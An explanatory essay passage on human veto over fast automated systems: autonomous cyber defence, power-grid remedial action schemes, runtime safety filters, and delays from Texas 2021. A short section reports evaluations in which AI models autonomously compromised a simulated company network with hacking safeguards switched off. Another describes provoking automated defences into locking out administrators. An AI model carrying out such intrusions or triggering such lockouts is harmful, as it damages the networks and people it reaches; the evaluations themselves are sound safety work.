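Ransomware falls between these extremes. *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, an older Microsoft text preserved on D365Hub, draws on dozens of cases and reports that analysts have less than 20 minutes to respond once an attacker starts deploying ransomware. That is enough time to press a button but perhaps not to work out which computers and accounts the attacker controls.

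Attackers can also change how much time defenders need. They can strike at night or on a holiday, when fewer analysts are on duty, or set off false alarms elsewhere to keep them busy. They can move slowly to avoid detection, or prepare every computer in advance so that the final step takes seconds. If a company allows ten minutes for approval because last year's attacks took longer, attackers who learn of the limit can plan around it.

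### AI models as attackers

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The institute, a government body, built the network with stronger security than in its earlier tests and without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

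In the tests described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems. The models had no internet access or login credentials, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than the institute had intended.

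*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median completion times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, a security team with good detection would have had ample time to approve an isolation. But nobody was responding to the attacks, so the models were under no time pressure, and these times are a poor guide to how fast they could attack a defended network.

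The low cost of AI-run attacks may affect human oversight sooner than their speed does. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, far less than a skilled person would charge for 15 hours' work. If attackers can run many such attempts at once, analysts will have more alerts to judge and less time for each, even if individual attacks get no faster.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in a November 2026 statement, *Cyber chief*, of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Two months earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

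### Asking first or acting alone

Many security products can either ask an analyst to approve each action (confirmation mode) or act first and inform the analyst afterwards (autonomous mode). If nobody responds, an attack continues in confirmation mode, and a mistaken isolation stays in place in autonomous mode.

Defender's attack disruption can autonomously isolate a computer, disable an account in the company's directory, or make other protected computers refuse connections from a suspicious device or user. According to jeffreyappel.nl, a practitioner's blog, the function is on by default once a company meets the technical requirements. A company may therefore have given up approval of individual actions without anyone there deliberately deciding to.

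*Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, from trackr.live, quotes Microsoft's rule that full automatic isolation applies only to end-user workstations, which excludes servers and other critical systems. The isolation is temporary, and security staff can end it early. Mistakes can still cause harm, and trackr.live gives the example of a user who cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes.

The case for confirmation rests partly on differences between attack and defence. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. As Martin summarises the argument, a failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a defensive mistake damages the live systems the defender is trying to protect. Attackers can also see clearly when they have succeeded, whereas defenders often can't tell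 whether an action worked. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

That conclusion is too broad if it covers every blocked packet or malicious file, because security software has handled these for years without individual approval. It is more persuasive for AI agents that choose among many actions. Chismon suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, which would allow some actions without approval. The NCSC is developing AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

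### Error rates and approval times

Microsoft says it maintains a precision of at least 99% for containment, meaning that no more than one in 100 of the software's detections is a false alarm. It calculates this from its customers' data and classifies the cases itself, using machine learning and its own experts. The figure does not include attacks that Defender missed.

Precision also depends on how often a company is attacked. Suppose the software wrongly isolates one workstation in a million on any given day. A company with 10,000 workstations would have three or four mistaken isolations a year. If it also had 360 correct ones, precision would be 99%. If it had only four correct ones, nearly half of all isolations would be mistakes, even though the software wrongly isolated workstations at the same rate.

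An analyst may not improve on an automated system that is right 99% of the time. The supervisor in the earlier example, who misjudged 6.5% of actions when one in 100 was wrong, would reject about 64 correct isolations to prevent nine mistaken ones. On an office network, where a mistaken isolation may set someone back a few hours and a missed attack may lose the company its data, this approval step would probably do more harm than good. A careful analyst with good evidence might do much better, but would need longer.

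It is harder to establish how long analysts take to approve a real isolation, because companies rarely publish those times. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes one example of a slow response. In an exercise run by the agency, government specialists attacked a critical infrastructure organisation with its consent. The organisation found evidence of their early activity but didn't act promptly on the malicious traffic, and the attackers went on to compromise its systems. Weak technical controls and human inaction both contributed to the delay, so an approval button alone would not have solved the problem.

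### A workstation that controls a pump or substation

Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Its owners are usually more cautious about automatic responses than managers of office computers, because disconnecting a control system can flood a street or leave a town without power, while disconnecting a laptop delays someone's work. Much of the equipment is also old, cannot run modern security software, and operates continuously, so engineers have few chances to test a new defence on it.

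Suppose an intruder appears to have taken over a workstation that operators use to control a pump filling a water tank. The pump receives its commands from a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that keeps running if it loses contact with the workstation. Isolating the workstation stops the intruder from sending more commands through it, but does not reverse any that the controller has already received. It also removes the operators' view of the water level and their usual means of stopping the pump, even if the last command was to keep pumping.

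How much this matters depends on how much room is left in the tank. If the tank gains 500 cubic metres an hour and has room for another 500, staff have an hour to use another workstation or drive to the pump and switch it off. If it has room for only 50, they have six minutes. A float switch that stops the pump at a high water level, without using the network, would provide a safe state and make isolation much less risky.

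When a substation's workstation is isolated, protection relays still clear short circuits, so the lines stay protected. But operators lose remote control of the breakers and perhaps their readings. On a quiet day they could send a crew instead. Isolation could have been very harmful on the morning of the Iberian blackout, when Spanish operators made more than 100 manual switching actions.

Leaving the workstation connected can be worse than isolating it. In December 2015, attackers took control of operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. At one company, the operators watched the cursor move and couldn't stop it. They had already lost control of their workstation, so isolating it would have done little further harm and might have kept some substations running. Crews restored power within hours by operating equipment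 manually.

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *A* the harm that isolation would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that isolation itself would cause. Isolation is worthwhile if

*p* × *A* > *C*

If, for illustration, *A* is $50,000 and *C* is $500 for an office laptop, isolation is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. For a control workstation with *A* at $2 million and *C* at $1 million, the threshold is 50%. If the intruder's commands have already reached the pump and *A* is only $800,000, less than *C*, isolation is the wrong choice even if the attack is certain. A security product's 99% precision is therefore not enough to decide whether to isolate, because it concerns only *p*. *A* and *C* depend on the water level or the state of the grid, which operators usually know better than security analysts.

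Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, consider a similar case, in which software detects malicious commands to a substation's protection relays. They would let the software isolate parts of the network and block suspicious traffic automatically, a form of pre-authorised envelope, but require a person's approval for changes to relay settings or physical switching. These limits prevent the software from opening a breaker by mistake, but they still allow it to isolate parts of the network, which can leave operators unable to see what is happening. The software would also call in a person when an action approaches a safety margin. That could cover the pump if the software has data on the water level.

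Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest, in a stylised scenario without measurements, that a smart grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. Relays already respond to electrical faults at that speed, whatever the cause, so the network defence may have longer. Operators might use that time to transfer control to a backup workstation before isolating the original one. The defence could also immediately disconnect the control network from the office network and the internet, while keeping local operators connected. This would stop an intruder working remotely, but not malicious software already running on the workstation.

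Microsoft limits automatic isolation to end-user workstations, but this may not protect a control room, because many operators use ordinary Windows computers and the product classifies computers by type, not by what they control. The owner may need to exclude the operator's computer explicitly. Microsoft generally advises against exclusions because they weaken the defence, but an exclusion is probably safer for a workstation that controls a pump without a float switch.

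### Provoking the defence into causing an outage

Many websites and company networks lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops people from guessing the password, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner by entering wrong passwords. Attackers can exploit more powerful defences in the same way, on a larger scale.

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how an attacker can imitate the signs of a serious attack well enough that the automatic response disables the company's own access. According to a summary on daily.dev, Enriquez demonstrated this against Microsoft Defender, which disabled every account in the company directory, including the administrators'. Microsoft advised keeping the function on and adjusting it for different groups of devices.

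High precision offers little protection against this tactic. Microsoft measures precision on activity in its customers' networks, where most attackers presumably want to avoid detection, whereas an attacker using this tactic wants to trigger the response. The detection may even be correct, since an attack is under way, but the response still causes the disruption the attacker wants.

Microsoft says security staff can undo every automatic action, but they need a working account to do so. If the response has disabled every administrator account, they may be unable to use their veto to end the lockout. A company can prepare for this by exempting an emergency account from the automatic response and storing its password offline.

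An attacker who deliberately triggers an automated response can cause only as much harm as the software is permitted to do. That could mean stopping the whole company if the software may disable every account, but only disrupting one operator's work if it may isolate just one workstation at a time. In a water plant, an intruder who does not know how to operate the pump could still make the operators' workstation look compromised, causing the software to isolate it and leaving the operators unable to see what the plant is doing.

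Requiring approval reduces this risk but does not remove it, because attackers can also deceive people, and a cautious manager may shut down more than necessary. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline halted a major American fuel pipeline for several days after ransomware infected its office computers, although the attackers had not taken control of the pipeline. Defensive software can also cause an outage without an attacker, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in July 2024.

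In CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, responded to Enriquez's findings by calling for companies to tune and test such tools. Security tests usually check whether an intruder can avoid the defence. Testers of an autonomous defence should also try to trigger it, then check whether staff can still log in and reverse its actions.

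## Limits approved in advance

When a machine acts too quickly for anyone to veto its individual actions, people can still decide beforehand what it may do. A pre-authorised envelope is a set of conditions, actions and limits, approved in advance, within which the machine may act without asking. A complete envelope has five parts:

1. A trigger, the condition that allows the machine to act.
2. A list of permitted actions.
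3. A size limit, such as the number of megawatts or user accounts that the machine may disconnect.
4. An expiry, after which the approval lapses unless someone renews it.
5. A person entitled to disarm it.

Under a general permission to "contain any attack", software can choose its own means, and nobody can establish afterwards whether it exceeded its authority, because almost any action might serve that goal. With an envelope approved in advance, an engineer can check the log to see whether the specified trigger occurred, whether the action was on the approved list and whether it stayed below the limit.

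Some envelopes also need a minimum. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022), from the body that monitors reliability on the western North American grid, asks planners to find the least action that would solve the problem and the most the grid could tolerate. Disconnecting too many customers, for example, can push the voltage too high.

### The scheme at Jim Bridger

The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming sends its power west over three 345-kilovolt and two 230-kilovolt lines. If one of these lines fails when they are heavily loaded, generation has to fall almost at once to keep the grid stable, so a remedial action scheme (RAS) disconnects generators. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers added three wind farms to the generators the scheme may disconnect.

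Every 200 milliseconds, the scheme recalculates up to 64 arming levels. Each one is the westward flow, in megawatts, above which a particular fault would require action. The amount to disconnect is usually

amount = westward flow − arming level − generation disconnected in the last five seconds

With 2,300 megawatts flowing west, an arming level of 1,800 and nothing yet disconnected, the scheme would disconnect about 500 megawatts. In simulations of the most critical faults, the coal units had to be off within five cycles of the alternating current (83 milliseconds) and the wind farms within eight (133 milliseconds).

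| Part of the envelope | Jim Bridger |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed fault while the westward flow is above the arming level, or a signal from a neighbouring company's scheme |
| Permitted actions | Disconnect coal units and any of three wind farms |
| Size limit | Two of the four coal units and, normally, 627 MW of wind at a time |
| Expiry | No end date, but a planner must re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years |
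| Person entitled to disarm | Usually the control-room operator, under the owner's procedures |

The wind limit has an exception. If two coal units and 627 megawatts of wind are not enough, the last step in the logic selects a combination of wind farms above the limit. The three farms together can produce 877 megawatts, so someone who had read only the limit would underestimate the worst case.

Operators can choose which coal units the scheme disconnects first. They can also adjust how it counts wind power. Disconnecting wind is less effective because the wind farms are farther away, and the engineers' studies found that disconnecting 130 megawatts of wind had about the same effect as 100 megawatts of coal. People approved the formula, its coefficients and the limits on the result, but nobody reviews the arming levels one by one because the scheme can produce more than 27 million a day.

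### What PRC-012-2 requires

The North American standard for such schemes is PRC-012-2, published as NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*. It took effect in January 2021 and was still current in August 2026. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the Texas reliability body, lists no successor among the standards due to take effect. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) contains no project to revise PRC-012-2.

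Before a new or substantially changed scheme enters service, its owner must send the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review them and reply in writing, unless the two agree on a different schedule. The owner must then resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer partly because it is less likely than the owner's business partners to have a stake in the scheme.

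The studies must cover two kinds of single component failure. If a faulty component makes the scheme act when it should not, the grid must remain stable, without cascading outages, overloaded equipment or unacceptable voltages. If a component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the rules require for the original fault.

These two tests can conflict. Suppose a scheme must disconnect 300 megawatts of demand in blocks of 100. Arming a fourth block means that any one can fail without harm, but a false alarm could then disconnect 400 megawatts. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, describe this over-arming as one alternative to duplicating equipment. Designers can reduce false alarms by having the scheme act only if two of three controllers agree. Jim Bridger has two independent systems with three controllers each. Such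 redundancy protects against broken hardware but not against a wrong setting that all the controllers share.

A planning body must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, because new lines, power plants or customers can make it ineffective or harmful. For schemes that already existed in 2021, the first deadline was 1 January 2026. Owners must also test how each scheme works at least every six years, with a first deadline of 1 January 2027. Schemes that could not contribute to a wider collapse are exempt from the single-failure tests, and their owners need to test them only every 12 years. A late evaluation breaches the standard but leaves the scheme armed, so the five-year cycle is weaker than an expiry date.

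The coal units at Jim Bridger must be off within 0.083 seconds, so a four-month review allows about 35 hours for each millisecond of action. This ratio makes the review look somewhat more thorough than it is, because the review covers every action the scheme may take for years, in conditions the reviewers can only estimate.

The standard also leaves out much fast equipment. According to WECC, the official definition of a remedial action scheme excludes ordinary fault protection, automatic reclosing and load shedding by separate relays. It also excludes equipment that remotely switches reactors to control voltage in place of an operator. The automatic reactor switching that investigators recommended after the Iberian blackout might therefore not need this review in North America.

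### Arming and disarming

A scheme can be in service without being armed. Some schemes are always armed, and others arm themselves when a measurement such as line flow passes a threshold. WECC recommends that operators at least be able to see whether an automatic scheme is armed. Operators arm manual schemes by following written procedures or a computer's recommendation. If a scheme can choose between customers at two substations, it makes an initial choice that the operator can override.

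The operator makes these decisions before a fault, when there may be minutes or hours to consider them. According to WECC's guide, the time available after a fault is a few cycles to less than a second for the fastest kinds of instability, several seconds for a slow voltage collapse and up to several minutes for an overheating line. A person might be able to deal with the overheating line by hand. Even the control room's main computer is too slow for the fastest cases, because it needs at least four seconds to collect data and send commands.

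Disarming a scheme is safe only if the grid can operate without it. With the Jim Bridger scheme in place, the lines to the west can carry 2,400 megawatts, but if the scheme fails completely, the plant must reduce its output to 1,300. An operator who wants to disarm the scheme should therefore reduce the output first.

Vetoing a remedial action scheme can be expensive as well as slow. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists arming such a scheme among the ways to send more power over existing lines. Once a company depends on that extra capacity, an operator who disarms the scheme may have to replace cheap electricity with more expensive supplies. Operators could therefore face considerable pressure to leave the scheme armed, even when they have doubts about it.

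In Ontario, for example, customers may also ask for an exclusion from automatic disconnection if it would endanger the public, damage equipment or break the law. This gives the people who would bear the consequences a veto over the list of permitted actions, which they can use long before a fault.

### Putting limits around a learned controller

Engineers at Jim Bridger can read the formula and work out what the scheme will do. They could not do this with a neural network, but they could set readable limits on its actions. The network would choose actions within those limits, and simpler software would enforce them.

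The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses two controllers. The more complex one usually performs better, but nobody can fully verify it. Engineers can prove that the simple one will keep the system safe from any starting point within a certain region. A monitor hands control to the simple one before the system leaves that region. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had new flight-control software and a second controller based on that of the older 747.

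The monitor has to switch early enough to keep the system within the approved limit. The water tank in the earlier cyber example gains 500 cubic metres an hour, so if the monitor checks the level every six minutes, the tank can gain 50 cubic metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch while the tank still has room for at least that much, plus whatever flows in while the pump is stopping.

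A safety filter corrects individual commands instead of replacing the controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter permits only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* starts positive and the condition always holds, then *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)*e*^(−*αt*), so the system never crosses the boundary. When the learned controller requests a command that would break the condition, the filter substitutes the closest one that satisfies it.

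For the tank, let *h* be the room left, in cubic metres. Pumping in *u* cubic metres an hour reduces *h* at the rate *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ *αh*. With *α* at 2 per hour, a learned controller that always requested 500 cubic metres an hour would get the following:

| Room left (m³) | Highest permitted rate (m³/h) | Rate after filtering (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 250 | 500 | 500 |
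| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

The filter has no effect until the tank has room for only 250 cubic metres more. An hour later, about 34 cubic metres of room would still be left. An engineer could review this envelope without knowing anything about the network, and could make the filter intervene earlier by reducing *α*. The calculation takes far less than a millisecond, so the same method can work in loops much faster than a water tank's.

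However, the guarantee depends on the measurements and the model. If the level sensor overstated the room left in the tank by 60 cubic metres, the filter would still allow 120 cubic metres an hour into a full tank. If rain could fill the tank and the pump could only add water, no pump command would prevent an overflow. The barrier prevents only the harm it describes. A learned controller that never ran the pump would satisfy it while the town ran out of water, so the engineers would need a second barrier to keep the level from falling too low.

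### Cyber playbooks

A security playbook is a prepared response to a type of attack. For example, if a workstation shows signs of ransomware, the playbook might have security software isolate it, end the user's sessions and alert an analyst. When the software takes these steps without asking for approval each time, the playbook is a standing permission to act.

An automated security playbook usually sets looser limits than a remedial action scheme. Its trigger is often a score from detection software, and the supplier can change what counts as suspicious with an overnight update. One security team may write, approve and edit the playbook in an afternoon, without an outside reviewer. The playbook may also set no limit on the size of its response. In Enriquez's demonstration, Microsoft's software disabled every account in a company's directory. A limit of five accounts an hour, unless a person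 approved more, would have let most administrators keep logging in, though it could also have slowed the response to a real attack on many accounts.

A four-month review would be too slow for playbooks, because attackers change their methods much faster. A company could instead slowly review the outer limits, such as how many accounts or which computers the software may ever disable, and let analysts revise the triggers daily within those limits. Expiry dates would also help. CACAO, a format from the standards body OASIS for playbooks that software can execute, has optional fields for a playbook's expiry date and for marking it as revoked.

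### Does approving the envelope approve each action?

Approving a limit in advance arguably means approving each action taken within it. A competent person studied and approved the rule "if this fault occurs, disconnect up to this much generation." The fault occurred, and the machine disconnected less than the limit. The person therefore approved the disconnection, much as someone who sets up a standing order at a bank approves each monthly payment.

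Even when everything works as planned, it is more accurate to say that engineers approved a policy, including its expected mistakes, than that they approved each disconnection. Suppose they expect one disconnection in 20 to be needless and accept this because the other 19 prevent blackouts. They would still have vetoed the needless one if they had been able to recognise it in time.

The argument also assumes that the approvers foresaw the situation. Testing gives this some support. Shah and colleagues replayed 130 cases through the Jim Bridger controllers and found some in which the scheme's response needed to change. They also ran each upgraded system in monitoring mode to check its decisions before putting it into service. But WECC concedes that it can be impractical to test every feature of a large scheme across the full range of grid conditions. Schemes can also interact, and Henneberg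 and Erwin counted 552 of them in North America in about 2016. In April 2025, Spain's automatic load shedding faced a kind of failure that it was not designed to handle.

Approvers must also know which settings are in service. Under PRC-012-2, an owner can change an arming threshold from 500 megawatts to 450 without a new review if nothing else about the scheme changes. Engineers can therefore correct a threshold quickly, but the threshold in service may differ from the one the coordinator approved.

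Finally, someone must be able to tell when conditions have left the envelope. IESO gives the conditions behind a limit, such as minimum voltages and flows on other lines, the same importance as the limit itself. If one of them is not met, the grid is no longer in a "known and secure state", even if the flow is below its limit. For the most critical limits, operators must restore such a state within 30 minutes, if necessary by disconnecting customers. They can apply this rule only to conditions that have been listed and are being measured.

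### South Australia, 28 September 2016

On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission lines in South Australia. The faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Nine wind farms then cut their output by a total of 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. At eight of them, the turbines had a protective setting that reduced power after a preset number of voltage dips within two minutes. The grid operator, AEMO, did not know about this setting or include it in its models of the wind farms.

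Replacement power flowed in from neighbouring Victoria over the Heywood interconnector. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, automatic protection disconnected the overloaded link. South Australia then had much less generation than demand. Its frequency fell too fast for automatic load shedding to prevent a blackout, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

Each device acted within its own limits. The turbines responded to the specified number of dips, and the interconnector's protection responded to a dangerous flow. The wind farms' owners were responsible for the turbine settings. AEMO had accepted the level of imports that day, but it assumed the wind farms would keep running through such dips. The argument from prior approval fails here because nobody had approved the combination of those settings and that level of imports.

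Operators also had little chance of noticing that the grid had moved outside its operating limits. They could see that lines were failing, but no display showed how many more voltage dips the turbines would tolerate. A review like the one in PRC-012-2 probably wouldn't have revealed that limit either, because the standard doesn't cover protection that disconnects equipment to prevent damage to it. The data centres that disconnected from the American grid in July 2024 had similar protection that counted dips.

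### How engineers have responded

The wind farms' owners changed the settings soon after the blackout, and AEMO concluded that the same number of dips would not cause a repeat. In 2018, Australia adopted rules whose strictest standard for new power plants requires them to keep running through up to 15 disturbances in five minutes. In 2020, a federal court fined the owner of the Snowtown 2 wind farm A$1 million for using dip-counting settings that it had not submitted for approval. These measures deal well with a known setting but give less protection against settings nobody has identified yet.

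Another response is to trigger on the effect instead of the cause. In December 2017, South Australia introduced a scheme that monitors for signs that the interconnector is about to fail, whatever the reason. It first makes batteries discharge, then disconnects some customers. Such a scheme could have responded to the loss of wind power without anyone knowing about the counters. However, WECC cautions that schemes that wait to measure the grid's response are usually too slow to prevent instability after the most severe disturbances. Faster schemes detect specific faults, which someone must have listed beforehand.

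Researchers working on learned controllers have moved toward a similar approach called runtime assurance, which includes Simplex, safety filters and related methods. The American F-16 fighter has carried one such system since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if a crash into the ground is imminent, rolls upright and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with the pilot, who can override it. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that a monitor can work at high speed, though terrain is much easier to map than the settings of other companies' equipment.

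For power grids, the evidence comes mainly from simulation. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues used a neural network to control a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself. They calculated in advance when a simpler controller should take over. This switching rule kept the microgrid safe even when they attacked the neural network, and it did not intervene much earlier than necessary. A monitor of this kind checks only the physical state and what could happen next, so it does not need a test for whether the situation is new to the network.

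The monitor needs an accurate model of the equipment. A monitor using AEMO's 2016 models would have predicted that the wind farms would keep running after the sixth dip. New American rules for solar, wind and battery plants may help to expose such errors. Since October 2026, according to Coyne, owners of the larger plants must show that their equipment is designed to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances. They will also have to keep recordings from real disturbances to prove that it did. Older plants have until January 2030 to finish installing the recorders, so engineers will rely partly on unconfirmed settings for several more years.

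## Delays that leave time for a veto

A machine that acts within limits people approved in advance still chooses each action alone. Delayed actuation gives people back some control over individual actions, because the machine waits a set time after choosing an action and then carries it out unless someone cancels. The wait lengthens the decision window, which can make a nominal veto usable. But it also delays every correct action, which can do more harm than the vetoes prevent.

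### Delays meant for other machines

Many fast systems already contain deliberate delays, but most give other equipment time to act. When several relays in a row could clear the same fault, the nearest one should act first because it disconnects the fewest customers. Engineers therefore set each relay further from the fault to wait a little longer. The US military design standard *UFC 3-520-01* sets the difference in delay between two relays at 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. GE Power Management's *Coordination Time in Feeder Relays* (2002) gives the same range, made up of 0.08 seconds for the nearer breaker to open, 0.10 seconds for overtravel (the movement of an older relay's mechanism after the current has stopped), and a safety margin.

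An alert person could press a button within that time but could not judge the fault. Cancelling the backup relay would also be dangerous, because the nearer breaker might still fail to open.

Other delays, such as the 0.3 seconds that a traffic conflict monitor waits, filter out false signals. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), the rules of the Texas grid operator, forbid frequency protection from disconnecting a power plant based on one instantaneous reading. Relays that cut off customers when the frequency falls to 58.5 hertz must wait six to 30 cycles (0.1 to 0.5 seconds).

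Boiling-water nuclear reactors delay an automatic pressure release long enough for an operator to stop it. During a small leak, the pressure in the reactor can stay too high for the low-pressure pumps to add cooling water, so a high-pressure pump has to keep the fuel covered. If that pump fails, an automatic system opens valves to release the pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* explains that a timer holds the valves shut to give the high-pressure pump time to restore the water level. The operator watches whether the level recovers, and can let the timer run out, restart it or block the release permanently. Another NRC document gives the delay as about two minutes and adds that the operator may also reset the system if the signals are wrong.

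A veto is valuable here because the sudden loss of pressure puts severe stress on the reactor vessel. Restarting the timer is a safer veto than blocking the release, because the valves will still open when the timer runs out again, even if the operator has misjudged the situation or is called away.

### When a delay is worth having

A delay is worth having if the harm it prevents when the machine is wrong exceeds the harm it causes when the machine is right. For a delay of *W*, the condition is

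*p* × *q*(*W*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × [*c*(*W*) + *f*(*W*) × *M*]

Several of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. On the left, *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q*(*W*) is the chance that a person stops a wrong action in time, and *L* is the loss a wrong action would cause. On the right, *c*(*W*) is the harm from carrying out a correct action late, *f*(*W*) is the chance that the person vetoes a correct action by mistake, and *M* is the further loss if that action is never carried out.

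Suppose one action in ten is wrong (*p* = 0.1), a person stops 60% of the wrong ones (*q* = 0.6), and *L* is 100, *c* is 3 and *M* is 200, in, say, thousands of dollars. The benefit per action is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6. If the person also vetoes 5% of right actions, the cost is 0.9 × (3 + 0.05 × 200) = 11.7, and the delay does more harm than good. If the person vetoes only 1% of right actions, the cost falls to 4.5 and the delay is worth having. The delay breaks even when the person vetoes about 1.8% of right actions. The 6.5% error rate in the earlier reaction-time experiment is far above that.

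The best length for a delay depends on how quickly *q* and *c* grow. The table uses the supervisor described earlier, whose median response time is 30 seconds. It assumes that a supervisor who responds in time stops 65% of wrong actions and 1% of right ones, and that each second of delay adds a loss of 0.05. These figures are also illustrative.

| Delay | Chance of stopping a wrong action | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
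|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 30 s | 33% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 60 s | 60% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 120 s | 65% | 6.5 | 7.2 | −0.7 |

A 10-second delay holds up every correct action and gives almost nobody time to use the veto. Extending the delay from 60 to 120 seconds stops few additional mistakes, because most people who are going to respond have done so by 60 seconds.

The harm from lateness can also jump instead of growing this steadily. After a short circuit near a generator, this happens once the delay exceeds the critical clearing time, because the generator then loses step with the grid. The values of *p* and *L* can also be hard to estimate if a company has seen few wrong actions, but it can measure *q* and *f* in exercises.

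### Nine minutes in Texas

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, freezing weather was disabling power plants across Texas faster than ERCOT could reduce demand. The grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz. Below 59.4 hertz, protection relays at many of the remaining plants started a nine-minute timer, after which they would disconnect the plants to protect them from damage. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* gives this sequence:

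| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (Hz) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | ERCOT orders the first 1,000 MW of customer disconnections |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | ERCOT orders another 3,000 MW |
| 1:51 | below 59.4 | The nine-minute timers start |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | Frequency reaches its lowest point |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.401 | Frequency rises above the trip level |
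| 2:00 | still rising | ERCOT orders another 2,000 MW, for a total of 10,500 MW |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. News reports often gave 4 minutes and 37 seconds instead, which is the time left on the timers. In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, his written answers to Congress as ERCOT's chief executive, Magness (2021) describes this remaining time as the time operators had to correct the frequency.

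A four-minute timer would have run out before the frequency recovered. The operators needed that long partly because ERCOT cannot disconnect customers itself. It orders an amount, and the transmission companies choose which customers to cut off. In such a case, carrying out the decision takes up much of the decision window. According to NERC, the last 5,500 megawatts of disconnections were still taking effect at 2:02, although ERCOT had ordered most of them seven minutes earlier.

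ERCOT's operators also could not cancel the timers, which belonged to the plants' owners. They could stop the plants from disconnecting only by removing the cause, which meant cutting off people's power in freezing weather. These power cuts reached 20,000 megawatts that evening and continued for nearly three days. They also left some of the gas facilities that supplied the power plants without electricity.

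If the timers had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, roughly 28% of what was still running. NERC concludes that this could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Automatic load shedding might have prevented that, but Magness doubted it would have worked on such a stressed grid. The standard stages in ERCOT's current rules require relays to disconnect at least 25% of demand by the time the frequency falls to 58.5 hertz. That minimum is slightly less than the share of generation at risk that night. Magness expected a complete blackout to last from several days to several weeks. When *L* is this large, a delay can be worth having even if a disaster is unlikely and operators often fail to prevent it.

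Engineers did not choose nine minutes to suit the operators. Turbines can usually tolerate a slightly low frequency for minutes, but a very low one may damage them quickly. For conventional plants, ERCOT therefore sets minimum delays that shrink as the frequency falls:

| Frequency | Minimum delay before a plant disconnects |
|---|---|
| Above 59.4 Hz | No automatic disconnection |
| Above 58.4 and up to 59.4 Hz | 9 minutes |
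| Above 58.0 and up to 58.4 Hz | 30 seconds |
| Above 57.5 and up to 58.0 Hz | 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz or below | None |

If the frequency had fallen about one more hertz, operators would have had only 30 seconds to act, and they needed several minutes. The grid was therefore never safe during the delay. Three more generators failed or dropped to zero output between 1:51 and 1:59, and a larger failure could have shortened that time at any moment.

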